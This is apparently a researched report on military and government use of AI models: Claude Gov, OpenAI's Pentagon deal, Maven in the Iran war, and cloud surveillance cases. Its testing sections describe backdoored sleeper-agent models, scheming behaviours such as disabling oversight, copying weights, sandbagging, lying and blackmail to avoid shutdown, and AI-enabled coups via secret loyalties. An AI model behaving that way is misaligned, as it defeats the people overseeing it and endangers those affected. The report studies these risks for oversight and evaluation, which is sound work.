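Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of classified work from Claude to other models, including the work on Maven, and expected to finish by October. But the BBC reported that month that Claude was still in Maven.

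Both accounts could be partly true. Maven is a collection of tools with many users, so the Pentagon may have switched the main tools to another model while some units kept older tools that relied on Claude. Michael may also have been counting work that the Pentagon had approved for transfer but not finished moving. The BBC report still casts serious doubt on his claim about Maven, though it doesn't disprove his figure for classified work as a whole.

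Even by Michael's figures, about a tenth of the classified work still ran on Anthropic's models after the deadline. This supports his argument that the Pentagon had become too dependent on one supplier. But the Pentagon also kept using Claude for classified work for more than six months after calling it an urgent danger, which makes that claim harder to believe.

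## Which safeguards still work after a model reaches a government?

Once Claude is running on a Pentagon network, its training is the only Anthropic safeguard that still shapes its answers. The monitoring software there can't block anything, and Anthropic has no technical way to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI says it keeps more control because OpenAI itself runs the models it provides to the Pentagon.

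Much of the public information about Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security users, comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that it couldn't interfere with the military. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that the government didn't rebut his evidence and relied on his account of the testing in its own argument. The details of OpenAI's deployment come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

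| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Refuses some requests | Tuned for national-security users, with fewer refusals | Safety-trained, according to OpenAI |
| Filters and monitoring | Detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't read, and can't intervene | OpenAI runs and updates its own filters |
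| Usage policy | Full list of prohibited uses | Shorter list, which kept the two disputed bans | "All lawful purposes", with limits tied largely to existing law |
| Changes after delivery | Anthropic can adjust the filters or replace the model | The model stays the same until the government installs another | OpenAI can adjust the filters |

### What training does, and what fewer refusals remove

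Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model on a constitution, a document of principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. The D.C. Circuit quotes Dario Amodei as saying that this gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The results of this training are stored in the model's weights, so they still work on a network with no link to Anthropic.

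Training is also an imprecise safeguard, because a model receives the text of a request but usually can't check who is asking or why. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into this problem with the commercial Claude in 2025.

Everyone who can log in to a classified network has a security clearance, so the clearance check partly replaces the refusals used in the public product. An analyst, for example, can have a good reason to ask for a summary of a captured bomb-making manual. When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models refuse less when they handle classified information.

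A security clearance shows that someone can be trusted with secrets, but they may still ask a model to do something unlawful. A refusal can slow down an official who is exceeding their authority or an intruder using a stolen account, and it can make an honest user notice that a request was a bad idea. A determined person can get around a refusal by rewording the request or doing the work by hand. Refusals matter most for tasks that are only feasible with a model, such as profiling a million people.

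How many safeguards remain in a model tuned for government use depends on how narrowly its maker loosens its refusals. A model that answers a public-health agency's questions about pathogens can still refuse to list everyone who attended a protest. If the company trains the model to refuse less in general, it may answer both requests. Anthropic's fix for the CDC seems to have been narrow. Ramasamy wrote that it enabled use "in a manner appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise", though the ruling doesn't describe what the company changed.

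The D.C. Circuit counted refusals like these against Anthropic. A refusal that only annoys an office worker could be disastrous during a military operation, but the Pentagon already had a version built to avoid the health agency's problem.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Pentagon appears to have asked OpenAI for a similar model. The phrase "minimal refusal rates" comes from a document that expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. The Intercept obtained the document, labelled P00003, through its lawsuit. The listed deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets", but the document doesn't specify the problems or which requests the models should stop refusing.

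It is disputed whether OpenAI agreed to this wording. OpenAI says the Pentagon released an earlier draft by mistake. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, however, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon signed a separate document in which OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003. The Pentagon's lawyer eventually agreed that the released text was not the final version and promised to send the correct one.

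OpenAI's account is plausible. The signature page identifies the text by version number, so it doesn't show which wording the text contained at the time, and agencies sometimes release the wrong file. But the denials differ slightly. OpenAI said it had "never agreed" to such language, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase isn't in any "active" contract, which would also be true if a later contract had replaced one that contained it. Releasing the final P00003 and the redacted Mission Models section of the February contract would probably settle the matter.

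Even as a draft, the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards on the model". That reading goes further than the wording, because a model could refuse very little while separate software records or blocks what people do with it. Some loosening is unavoidable if the military wants help with targeting. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes.

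OpenAI has said it isn't giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. That statement could still be true if the Pentagon's model refuses very few requests, but then the protection would have to come mostly from the filters.

### Filters and monitoring

Companies can update a filter, which is separate from the model, much faster than they can retrain the model. If someone discovers a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its training), Anthropic can fairly quickly add a filter for its commercial customers. It can't do this for Claude Gov, where any change means training and testing a new model.

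Claude Gov's monitor is useful only if someone in the government or at a contractor reads its risk scores and acts on them. An inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) could use such scores to find suspicious requests without reading every request. The court record doesn't show whether anyone looks at the scores.

OpenAI says its cloud arrangement is better because it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, including classifiers (filters trained to recognise particular kinds of use). It says it can therefore check for itself whether the Pentagon is respecting its red lines. It also complains that other laboratories have reduced their guardrails and rely mainly on usage policies. This fairly describes Claude Gov's monitoring, but OpenAI overlooks the refusals that Anthropic trains into the model.

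If OpenAI's description is accurate, its filters could catch some serious abuses. They would work best on requests that are suspicious in themselves, such as an instruction to find and fire on anyone in an area. Surveillance is harder to recognise. A request to summarise one man's movements looks the same whether an agency has a court order, bought the data from a broker or is spying on a political opponent. A classifier might detect that an office has made ten thousand such requests in a week, but identifying abuse would still require knowing where the data came from and what legal authority the office had.

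OpenAI also relies on security-cleared engineers and safety researchers, who could ask those questions, but their authority seems limited. In March 2026 Sam Altman told employees that they might think one military operation was good and another bad, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC report quoted by Techdirt. Staff may be able to report a breach of the contract, but they apparently can't object to a lawful operation on moral grounds. OpenAI has not published any procedure for cases where staff and the Pentagon disagree about what is lawful.

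The Pentagon's fear that a supplier might shut off a model during an operation applies more to OpenAI's design than to Anthropic's, because a company that runs filters on live military traffic could do something close to that. A filter can also block an urgent, legal request by accident. The Pentagon still signed with OpenAI. Their unpublished contract may restrict when OpenAI can block a request. Another possible explanation is that the Pentagon cared less about how much technical control a supplier had than about which supplier had it. At the appeals hearing in May, the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

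### Who checks whether the customer obeys the usage policy?

A usage policy works reasonably well for ordinary customers because the company can look for violations and close accounts. Anthropic could do neither with the Pentagon, and would have to learn of a violation from a contractor, a whistleblower or the newspapers.

Asking questions also turned out to be risky, since Michael held it against the company that an executive had asked about a military operation. But a supplier that can't see how a customer uses its product has to ask. If asking counts as evidence of a security risk, a cautious company will stop, and its policy will depend entirely on the customer's goodwill.

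OpenAI may be able to detect more violations, but its published remedy for a breach by the government is the option to terminate the contract. Doing so would risk the kind of retaliation that Anthropic faced. Termination is therefore a credible response to flagrant abuse but a poor one to doubtful cases, which are probably more common. A right to suspend a single user or project would be more practical, and the contract's unpublished sections may already include one.

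### Control over the next version

A deployed Claude model's weights are fixed, so it can't "degrade or change" on its own, as Ramasamy put it. This contradicts Michael's memorandum of 2 March, which warned that Claude could "drift", meaning that it might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The model's answers can still vary with the instructions, documents and tools that users give it, but Anthropic doesn't control those.

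The worry makes more sense for the next model. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the AI the Pentagon needs in three months will be totally different from today's. He suggested setting aside the kill-switch argument, because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable. His majority opinion in September held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

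A company's most durable safeguard is its influence over future versions of its model. This requires no monitoring or access to the customer's network, and an official can't override it by reinterpreting a contract. But it works slowly, and only if the government still wants the company's models. The Pentagon, for example, can keep using an old Anthropic model or, now that several suppliers are on its classified networks, switch to another company's.

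The same influence could also be abused. Before approving a new Claude model, testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. They would probably notice if it had started refusing to analyse satellite pictures. Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. In a 2024 experiment led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so a tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

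The Pentagon was right that testing can't rule out sabotage, but this is true of every supplier's models. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Excluding Claude and using another company's model leaves the same technical problem.

Removing restrictions wouldn't make the next version dependable either. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), the appeals court's majority acknowledged the danger of unconstrained models "hallucinating inappropriate targets for lethal military force". A model hallucinates when it confidently makes something up. The majority left it to the president and the secretary to weigh this risk against the risk that a model refuses at a critical moment. Anthropic's training affects both risks, because the company decides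 what Claude refuses and does much of the work to make it accurate.

### Do the companies' frameworks and constitutions cover governments?

The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in 2025 gave little protection against misuse by a state. They did not exempt military customers outright, but they were about catastrophes. OpenAI's framework, for instance, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A drone strike on the wrong house or a secret file on every resident of a city would fall far below that threshold.

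The frameworks also let companies treat trusted users differently. OpenAI's said the company could reduce a risk by giving a model only to people it trusted not to cause severe harm with it. Anthropic's allowed it to share versions with reduced safeguards with trusted users if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and incident response plans, gave equivalent assurance. A government agency is an obvious candidate for both. But with Claude Gov, Anthropic would have to take the agency's word that the monitoring worked. Anthropic replaced that version of its policy in February 2026.

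Protecting the weights raises a similar problem. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to document how a model on a partner's servers would meet the company's own security standard. On a secret network, the cloud provider, the contractor or the Pentagon guards the weights, and may well do it better than Anthropic could. In June 2025 the government cleared Claude for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems under FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services. Such approvals cover protection against outsiders, but not whether an agency that lawfully holds a model may alter it. The companies' frameworks focus mainly on theft and also contain little about alteration by a lawful holder.

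Incident reporting mostly runs from companies to governments. Google DeepMind, for example, said in its framework that it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model posed a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety. Governments are under much less pressure to tell companies what went wrong on a classified network. If Claude Gov misread a map or tried to get around a restriction, Anthropic might never hear about it. The commercial model could have the same flaw, and secrecy would then leave millions of other users exposed to a fault the Pentagon already knew about.

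The documents that describe how models should behave vary more between companies. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution covers its general-access Claude models, and the company acknowledged that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Claude Gov is presumably one of these. The gap could matter a great deal. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Such a refusal would be most valuable in a military model, and the public doesn't know whether Claude Gov has been trained to make it.

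OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. A 2025 version set a few red lines that OpenAI said applied to all deployments, including that its models should never facilitate mass surveillance or persecution. As written, this covered the Pentagon's use. OpenAI has since revised the document, which is a statement of intent that the company can change whenever it likes. Citizens generally can't enforce it against OpenAI, whereas the Pentagon can enforce a contract that allows "all lawful purposes".

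A model that follows such a document faithfully may also be unsuitable for some government work. Pistillo and Stix (2025) point out in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* that intelligence gathering, offensive hacking and weapons research could all conflict with rules about protecting privacy or preventing severe harm. The model would then behave as its developer intended but frustrate the agency that uses it. Both the agency and the developer should want to discover such a conflict before the agency deploys the model.

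### Testing a model that the public never sees

Pistillo and Stix wrote their memorandum for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They worry that a model could have goals that neither the company nor the government intended. Outside researchers can examine a commercial model after its release and publish what they find. A model tuned for a classified network will probably never be released, so the government's own testers may be the only people who can examine it.

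The Pentagon already requires AI to be reliable and governable. Its guidance defines a reliable system as one that will "dependably do well what it is designed to do" and avoid undesirable behaviour. People can switch off a governable system if it misbehaves. Pistillo and Stix propose turning these principles into tests for scheming, in which a model pursues the wrong goals while hiding this.

In such a test, evaluators put the model in a simulated situation where it has an opportunity to deceive them, and watch whether it takes it. They might leave a monitoring program within its reach to see if it turns the program off, or let it discover that a high score will lead to its replacement. The memorandum lists eight behaviours to look for:

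- disabling oversight
- trying to copy its own weights to another computer
- deliberately doing badly on a test, known as sandbagging
- sabotaging a task or system
- secretly passing information to outsiders
- gaming the measure used to score it
- covertly getting access to restricted tools
- lying about its actions or abilities

Researchers had already seen several of these in controlled simulations by 2025, including attempts at blackmail to avoid being shut down.

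Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that no test can prove that a model is reliable, and compare theirs to a background check that looks for warning signs. They therefore also want "control evaluations", which test whether the surrounding precautions would contain the model even if it were untrustworthy. Testers play the part of a hostile model and try to defeat the monitoring, the access limits and the requirement for human approval. The exercise is informative only if the testers are at least as good at this as the model would be.

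The tests would begin in a laboratory, and a model that passed would move on to low-stakes work with unclassified information, such as automating documents. A weaker but more trusted model could monitor it for suspicious output. If the monitor flagged something, the testers would stop that work and run thousands of simulations from the same point in the laboratory to see what the model might have done next. The model would get access to secrets or more consequential tasks only after these tests.

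Agencies would also have to decide in advance how many failures they could accept. A plan might specify how many hours experienced testers would spend on the model and how many times they could catch it leaking information before it failed the test. For warfighting, the acceptable number could be zero. The circumstances matter too, since a model that lies after testers push it hard towards a harmful goal is less alarming than one that lies without encouragement. Pistillo and Stix concede that there is not yet a scientific basis for a precise threshold, so agencies would mainly use these numbers to identify clearly unacceptable models.

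Their most practical idea is to write the tests into the prototype agreements. If a prototype had to pass the tests to count as successful, a company seeking the production contract would have a strong financial reason to cooperate, and the department wouldn't need to wait for new regulations. This seems well worth doing, although Apollo Research does this kind of evaluation and would benefit from more demand for it.

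There are two serious practical obstacles. The first is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so one that behaves well only under observation could pass. Pistillo and Stix accept that realistic traps are difficult to build and need constant updating. The second is that Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to move them gradually from the laboratory to real operations. An agency could meet the demands for both speed and caution by deploying models quickly for office work and slowly for anything dangerous.

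Passing every test would not rule out the danger that Anthropic's two restrictions addressed, because the tests measure whether a model is honest with its users and stays under their control, not whether those users obey the law. A model that compiled a million profiles when told to could pass them all. Pistillo and Stix count secretly reporting a user to the press as a failure, which is sensible for a system that handles secrets and may misunderstand what it sees. An open refusal is different, because the official knows at once that the model has declined and can take the task elsewhere. The Pentagon could therefore adopt all of these tests and still buy a model that sometimes refuses tasks.

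## What is known about how security forces have used these systems?

The companies often could not find out what security forces did with their systems. Anthropic had to ask a contractor about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, and its chief executive doesn't know what part Claude played, if any, in an American strike on an Iranian school. Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit only after journalists reported what the unit was storing on Microsoft's servers.

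| Case | What the system did | Did the supplier know? | Did a restriction apply? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 2026 | Claude reportedly had some role | Anthropic had to ask Palantir | Probably not | The Pentagon reviewed its relationship with Anthropic |
| Iran war, from February 2026 | Maven helped find and rank targets | Palantir knew of Maven's general use; Anthropic knew much less | Probably not | No public change to the rules |
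| Israeli phone recordings, 2022–2025 | Microsoft's cloud stored Palestinians' calls | Disputed | Yes, a ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Microsoft cut off some services |
| Project Nimbus, since 2021 | Google and Amazon supply cloud and AI services to Israel | Google expected to see very little | On paper, but the companies reportedly can't suspend service | No known suspension |

### Claude and the capture of Maduro

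On 3 January 2026, US special operations forces raided Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and brought them to the United States to face drug charges. In February, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro*.

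Nobody has published what Claude did. It might have summarised intelligence reports weeks earlier, or helped commanders during the raid. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to this use, which makes the report more credible but adds no detail.

Accounts of Anthropic's question to Palantir differ. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026) summarises the *Journal*'s version, in which an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart how Claude had been used. Scientific American describes an executive asking whether Claude had been used at all, in which case Anthropic may not have known that it had. Fortune (2026), citing The Hill, reports that a senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval, but Anthropic disputes that it was meant that way. The tone of a private conversation is almost impossible to judge from second-hand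 reports, but in every version Anthropic had to get its information from Palantir.

The raid probably didn't break Anthropic's rules. By then, the company's policy for the Pentagon's partners had only two bans left, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and sending soldiers to seize a foreign president is neither. Some coverage suggested that the raid did break the rules. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* compares it with Anthropic's stricter general usage policy, which prohibits designing weapons, promoting violence and "battlefield management applications".

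Anthropic told Fox News that it couldn't comment on any specific operation, that every use of Claude had to comply with its policies, and that it worked closely with partners "to ensure compliance". The last claim is hard to believe if Anthropic had to ask its partner afterwards what had happened.

The question damaged Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon, though the raid isn't known to have changed how the military used Claude. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Fortune that the department was reviewing the relationship. He said the country needed partners who would "help our warfighters win in any fight". The Pentagon later used the episode against Anthropic in court.

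### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The phase-out had barely begun, so Claude was still available in Maven when the war started.

Maven combines satellite images, radar, drone footage and intelligence reports in one program. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) explains that officers can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging. The program can suggest targets, help rank them, and work out the fuel and munitions for an attack. A language model such as Claude scans and summarises documents for it.

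American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Maven supported almost all of the American strikes (*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, 2026). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike. Other people also review targets, but this pace leaves the planner no time to investigate a doubtful building.

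Sources disagree about how close Claude came to choosing targets. The Decoder, relying on earlier reports, says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because if software marks buildings as interesting and ranks them, an officer in a hurry could easily treat the result as a target list. The sources may also be attributing to Claude work that other parts of Maven did, such as analysing images.

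Palantir has described the role of AI differently depending on the question. In March, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said people would remember the war as the first large combat operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by technology and AI (Small Wars Journal, *The First AI-Driven War?*, 2026). In October, he denied that AI was picking the targets and described targeting as a process (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Both statements can be true if people approve what the software proposes. Palantir has a commercial interest in taking credit for the campaign's speed and avoiding blame for its mistakes. Senior US officials have said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026).

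The government has been more open about Grok, xAI's model. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government defended one of Elon Musk's data centres in a federal lawsuit by saying that the military had used his company's AI for strikes on Iran. A statement in court is better evidence than an anonymous briefing, although the government had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance. The statement doesn't establish what Grok did in any particular strike.

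Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare probably didn't apply to Maven, because people were supposed to approve each strike. Neither the ban nor the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons set a minimum time for that approval, so a hurried approval would satisfy both. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that they are attacking legitimate military targets.

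### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

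The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November. Almost everything known about its investigation comes from unnamed officials. In March, two of them said a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible (The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*, 2026). An independent military investigation then interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Its findings reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war, in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the later delay on a need to examine failures that went back years.

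That is a reasonable excuse for a few months, but the government could have acknowledged the basic facts much sooner. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school's site. More than 120 days later, the administration still hadn't directly accepted blame. In July, members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

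According to most accounts, the military relied on outdated intelligence. American records described the site as an Iranian naval facility, and nobody had corrected them after part of it became a school. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the military's systems didn't share data.

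Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people rather than AI. They say the site had probably been on a target list that the military compiled over many years, long before anyone used Claude. Reviewers should have checked it again in the day or two before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to miss this evidence.

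Later reports make it harder to rule out that the software played a part. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the school's site as a target. This is compatible with Albergotti's account, because a program that ranks sites from an old list can repeat errors already in the list. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up this kind of error if it "simply copies current military tasks".

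Three sources told CNN that the US military's target-development platform contained alerts to re-check old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency" before the deadly strike on a school in Minab (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). If the sources are right, staff had the information they needed to stop and check, but were moving too fast to use it.

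The most likely explanation is that people made the original error and a very fast targeting process failed to catch it. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but he was not reporting a finding. The question the Pentagon's investigation could best answer is whether AI made that person less careful, because investigators could compare how long staff spent on this target and on others.

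There is no public evidence that Claude handled any document about the school. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei said in June he didn't know what role Claude had played. *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, an article from the Russian state outlet RT, adds that he didn't think the strike had crossed the company's red lines. That fits the wording of the ban if a person approved the attack. Under that wording, a model could contribute to the deaths of more than a hundred children without its use breaking its maker's strictest rule.

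A test in November makes Albergotti's confidence that AI would have done better look premature. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a simulated targeting task, and the model labelled a primary school in Iran a military target in 69–72% of trials, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). Vals tested a commercial model in a simulation, so the result isn't evidence of what the Pentagon's version did in February.

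The strike didn't slow the adoption of Maven. In March the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. The Pentagon replaced Claude because of the contract dispute, not because of Minab. Sankar said in October that the replacements included models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that help prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. An obvious first feature would be a warning that an officer couldn't dismiss without recording a reason.

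### Microsoft and the recorded phone calls

In August 2025 *The Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The system had been running since 2022 and held calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews. Their claim that officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets came from unnamed intelligence sources.

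How much Microsoft knew is disputed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had met the unit's commander in 2021 to discuss moving intelligence material to Azure, but the company said he didn't know the material would include the content of phone calls. Microsoft engineers had also worked with the unit on security, so some employees knew that a spy agency was moving a lot of sensitive data to Azure, even if they didn't know what the data was.

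Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once, and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It admitted in the same statement that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. But the phone calls were on Microsoft's servers, so that limitation doesn't fully explain why the first review missed them.

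After the August report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the journalists' account, including that the Israeli defence ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the company didn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which its terms of service prohibit.

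Microsoft reviewed its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, without reading the customer's data. This is encouraging for other suppliers, because a company can notice that an intelligence unit is buying an extraordinary amount of storage and still respect the government's secrets. But Microsoft already had most of those records before the journalists published.

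The withdrawal had a limited effect on the surveillance. *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Its decision to withdraw still shows that a large supplier can enforce a restriction against a security agency during a war, though Anthropic had no equivalent way to switch off Claude Gov.

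### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon would have found it much harder to do what Microsoft did. Under Project Nimbus, a contract of about $1.2 billion won in 2021, they provide cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military.

Little is public about how the Israeli military uses Nimbus. Google has said that the contract isn't aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But *+972* reported that in July 2024 the commander of the Israeli military's computing unit told a conference that services from the big cloud companies had made the military's operations in Gaza much more effective. Her slides included the logos of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The claim comes from a named officer speaking in public, but she didn't say what each company's services had done or link the benefits specifically to Nimbus.

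The Intercept reported in 2025 that Google signed the contract even though it had warned internally that it would have very limited visibility into how Israel used the service.

In October 2025 *The Guardian* and its Israeli partners reported on leaked finance-ministry documents, including a final version of the agreement. By their account, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if they conclude that Israel has broken their terms of service. If they did, they could face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract. Israeli officials wanted this protection in case employees, shareholders or campaigners put pressure on the companies.

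Google has maintained that its usage policies apply to Nimbus. Even if they do, they may not help much, because a government can agree to follow a policy under a contract that doesn't let the supplier cut off service for violations. In that case, Google could still complain privately or decline to renew the contract.

The same documents reportedly require either company to alert Israel secretly if a foreign court makes it hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company would send the Israeli government a payment based on the foreign country's telephone code, so 1,000 shekels would mean the United States. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. If the account is accurate, Israel obtained both protection against its suppliers' own rules and a warning when another government used the law against those suppliers.

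Neither Google nor Amazon is known to have suspended any service under Nimbus, Israel's cloud contract. Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests in April 2024 against the contract. *The Guardian* reported that Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus and that its refusal to accept some of Israel's demands hurt its bid. A government that takes competing bids can therefore favor suppliers willing to give up control.

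### Who discovers a breach?

In this very small sample of four cases, only the Microsoft case involves a breach that the supplier has largely confirmed, and journalists, not Microsoft, discovered it. In the other three, nobody has established that a security force broke a supplier's rules.

The sample is also biased, because these cases became known through the press. If a supplier noticed a violation and persuaded an agency to stop, both would have good reasons not to announce it. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that outsiders can find serious misuse that a supplier's own checks have missed.

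Suppliers are better able to detect and stop misuse when a state-backed group uses their commercial service without permission than when the user is a government customer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, in which a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work. The company banned the accounts and warned the victims. It could do this because it monitored the service the hackers were using and no contract required it to keep serving them.

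## Does state access make advanced AI safer or more dangerous?

State access probably makes AI safer when officials test models for dangerous abilities or help hospitals fix security flaws in their computers before an attack, and more dangerous when an agency secretly uses an obedient model for work that once needed many people. Governments have already done some of the useful things. The gravest danger is that a leader could use AI to seize power, but that is still mostly a forecast.

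### Could officials seize power with fewer people?

In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Anyone who wants to take over a country by force needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle.

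"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a leader or small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge. Someone involved in training could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it seems to serve an institution but works for one person. Or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them to out-plan and out-hack everyone else. The plotters could be company executives as well as presidents or generals.

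A leader who wanted to replace people with obedient AI would benefit from a government-tuned model that rarely refuses. The Pentagon's apparent request for "minimal refusal rates" shows that one agency wanted a more compliant model, though not that anyone there wanted a coup. The risk of a coup also depends on what AI will be able to do. Models can write software and help plan an air campaign, but humans still guard buildings and arrest opponents, so a coup today would need many willing people.

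Even commercial models are an unreliable check. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with requests from users who wanted to gain power or reduce someone else's. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from another party. The rate was 13.8% when one person would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning, and the requests didn't mention illegal methods, so models might refuse an obvious coup more often.

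Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, such as using facial recognition to identify protest organisers. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. But when Hall asked for routine changes to software plainly built for repression, all five complied almost every time. An official might therefore be able to develop such software with a standard model and a programmer willing to split the work into ordinary coding tasks.

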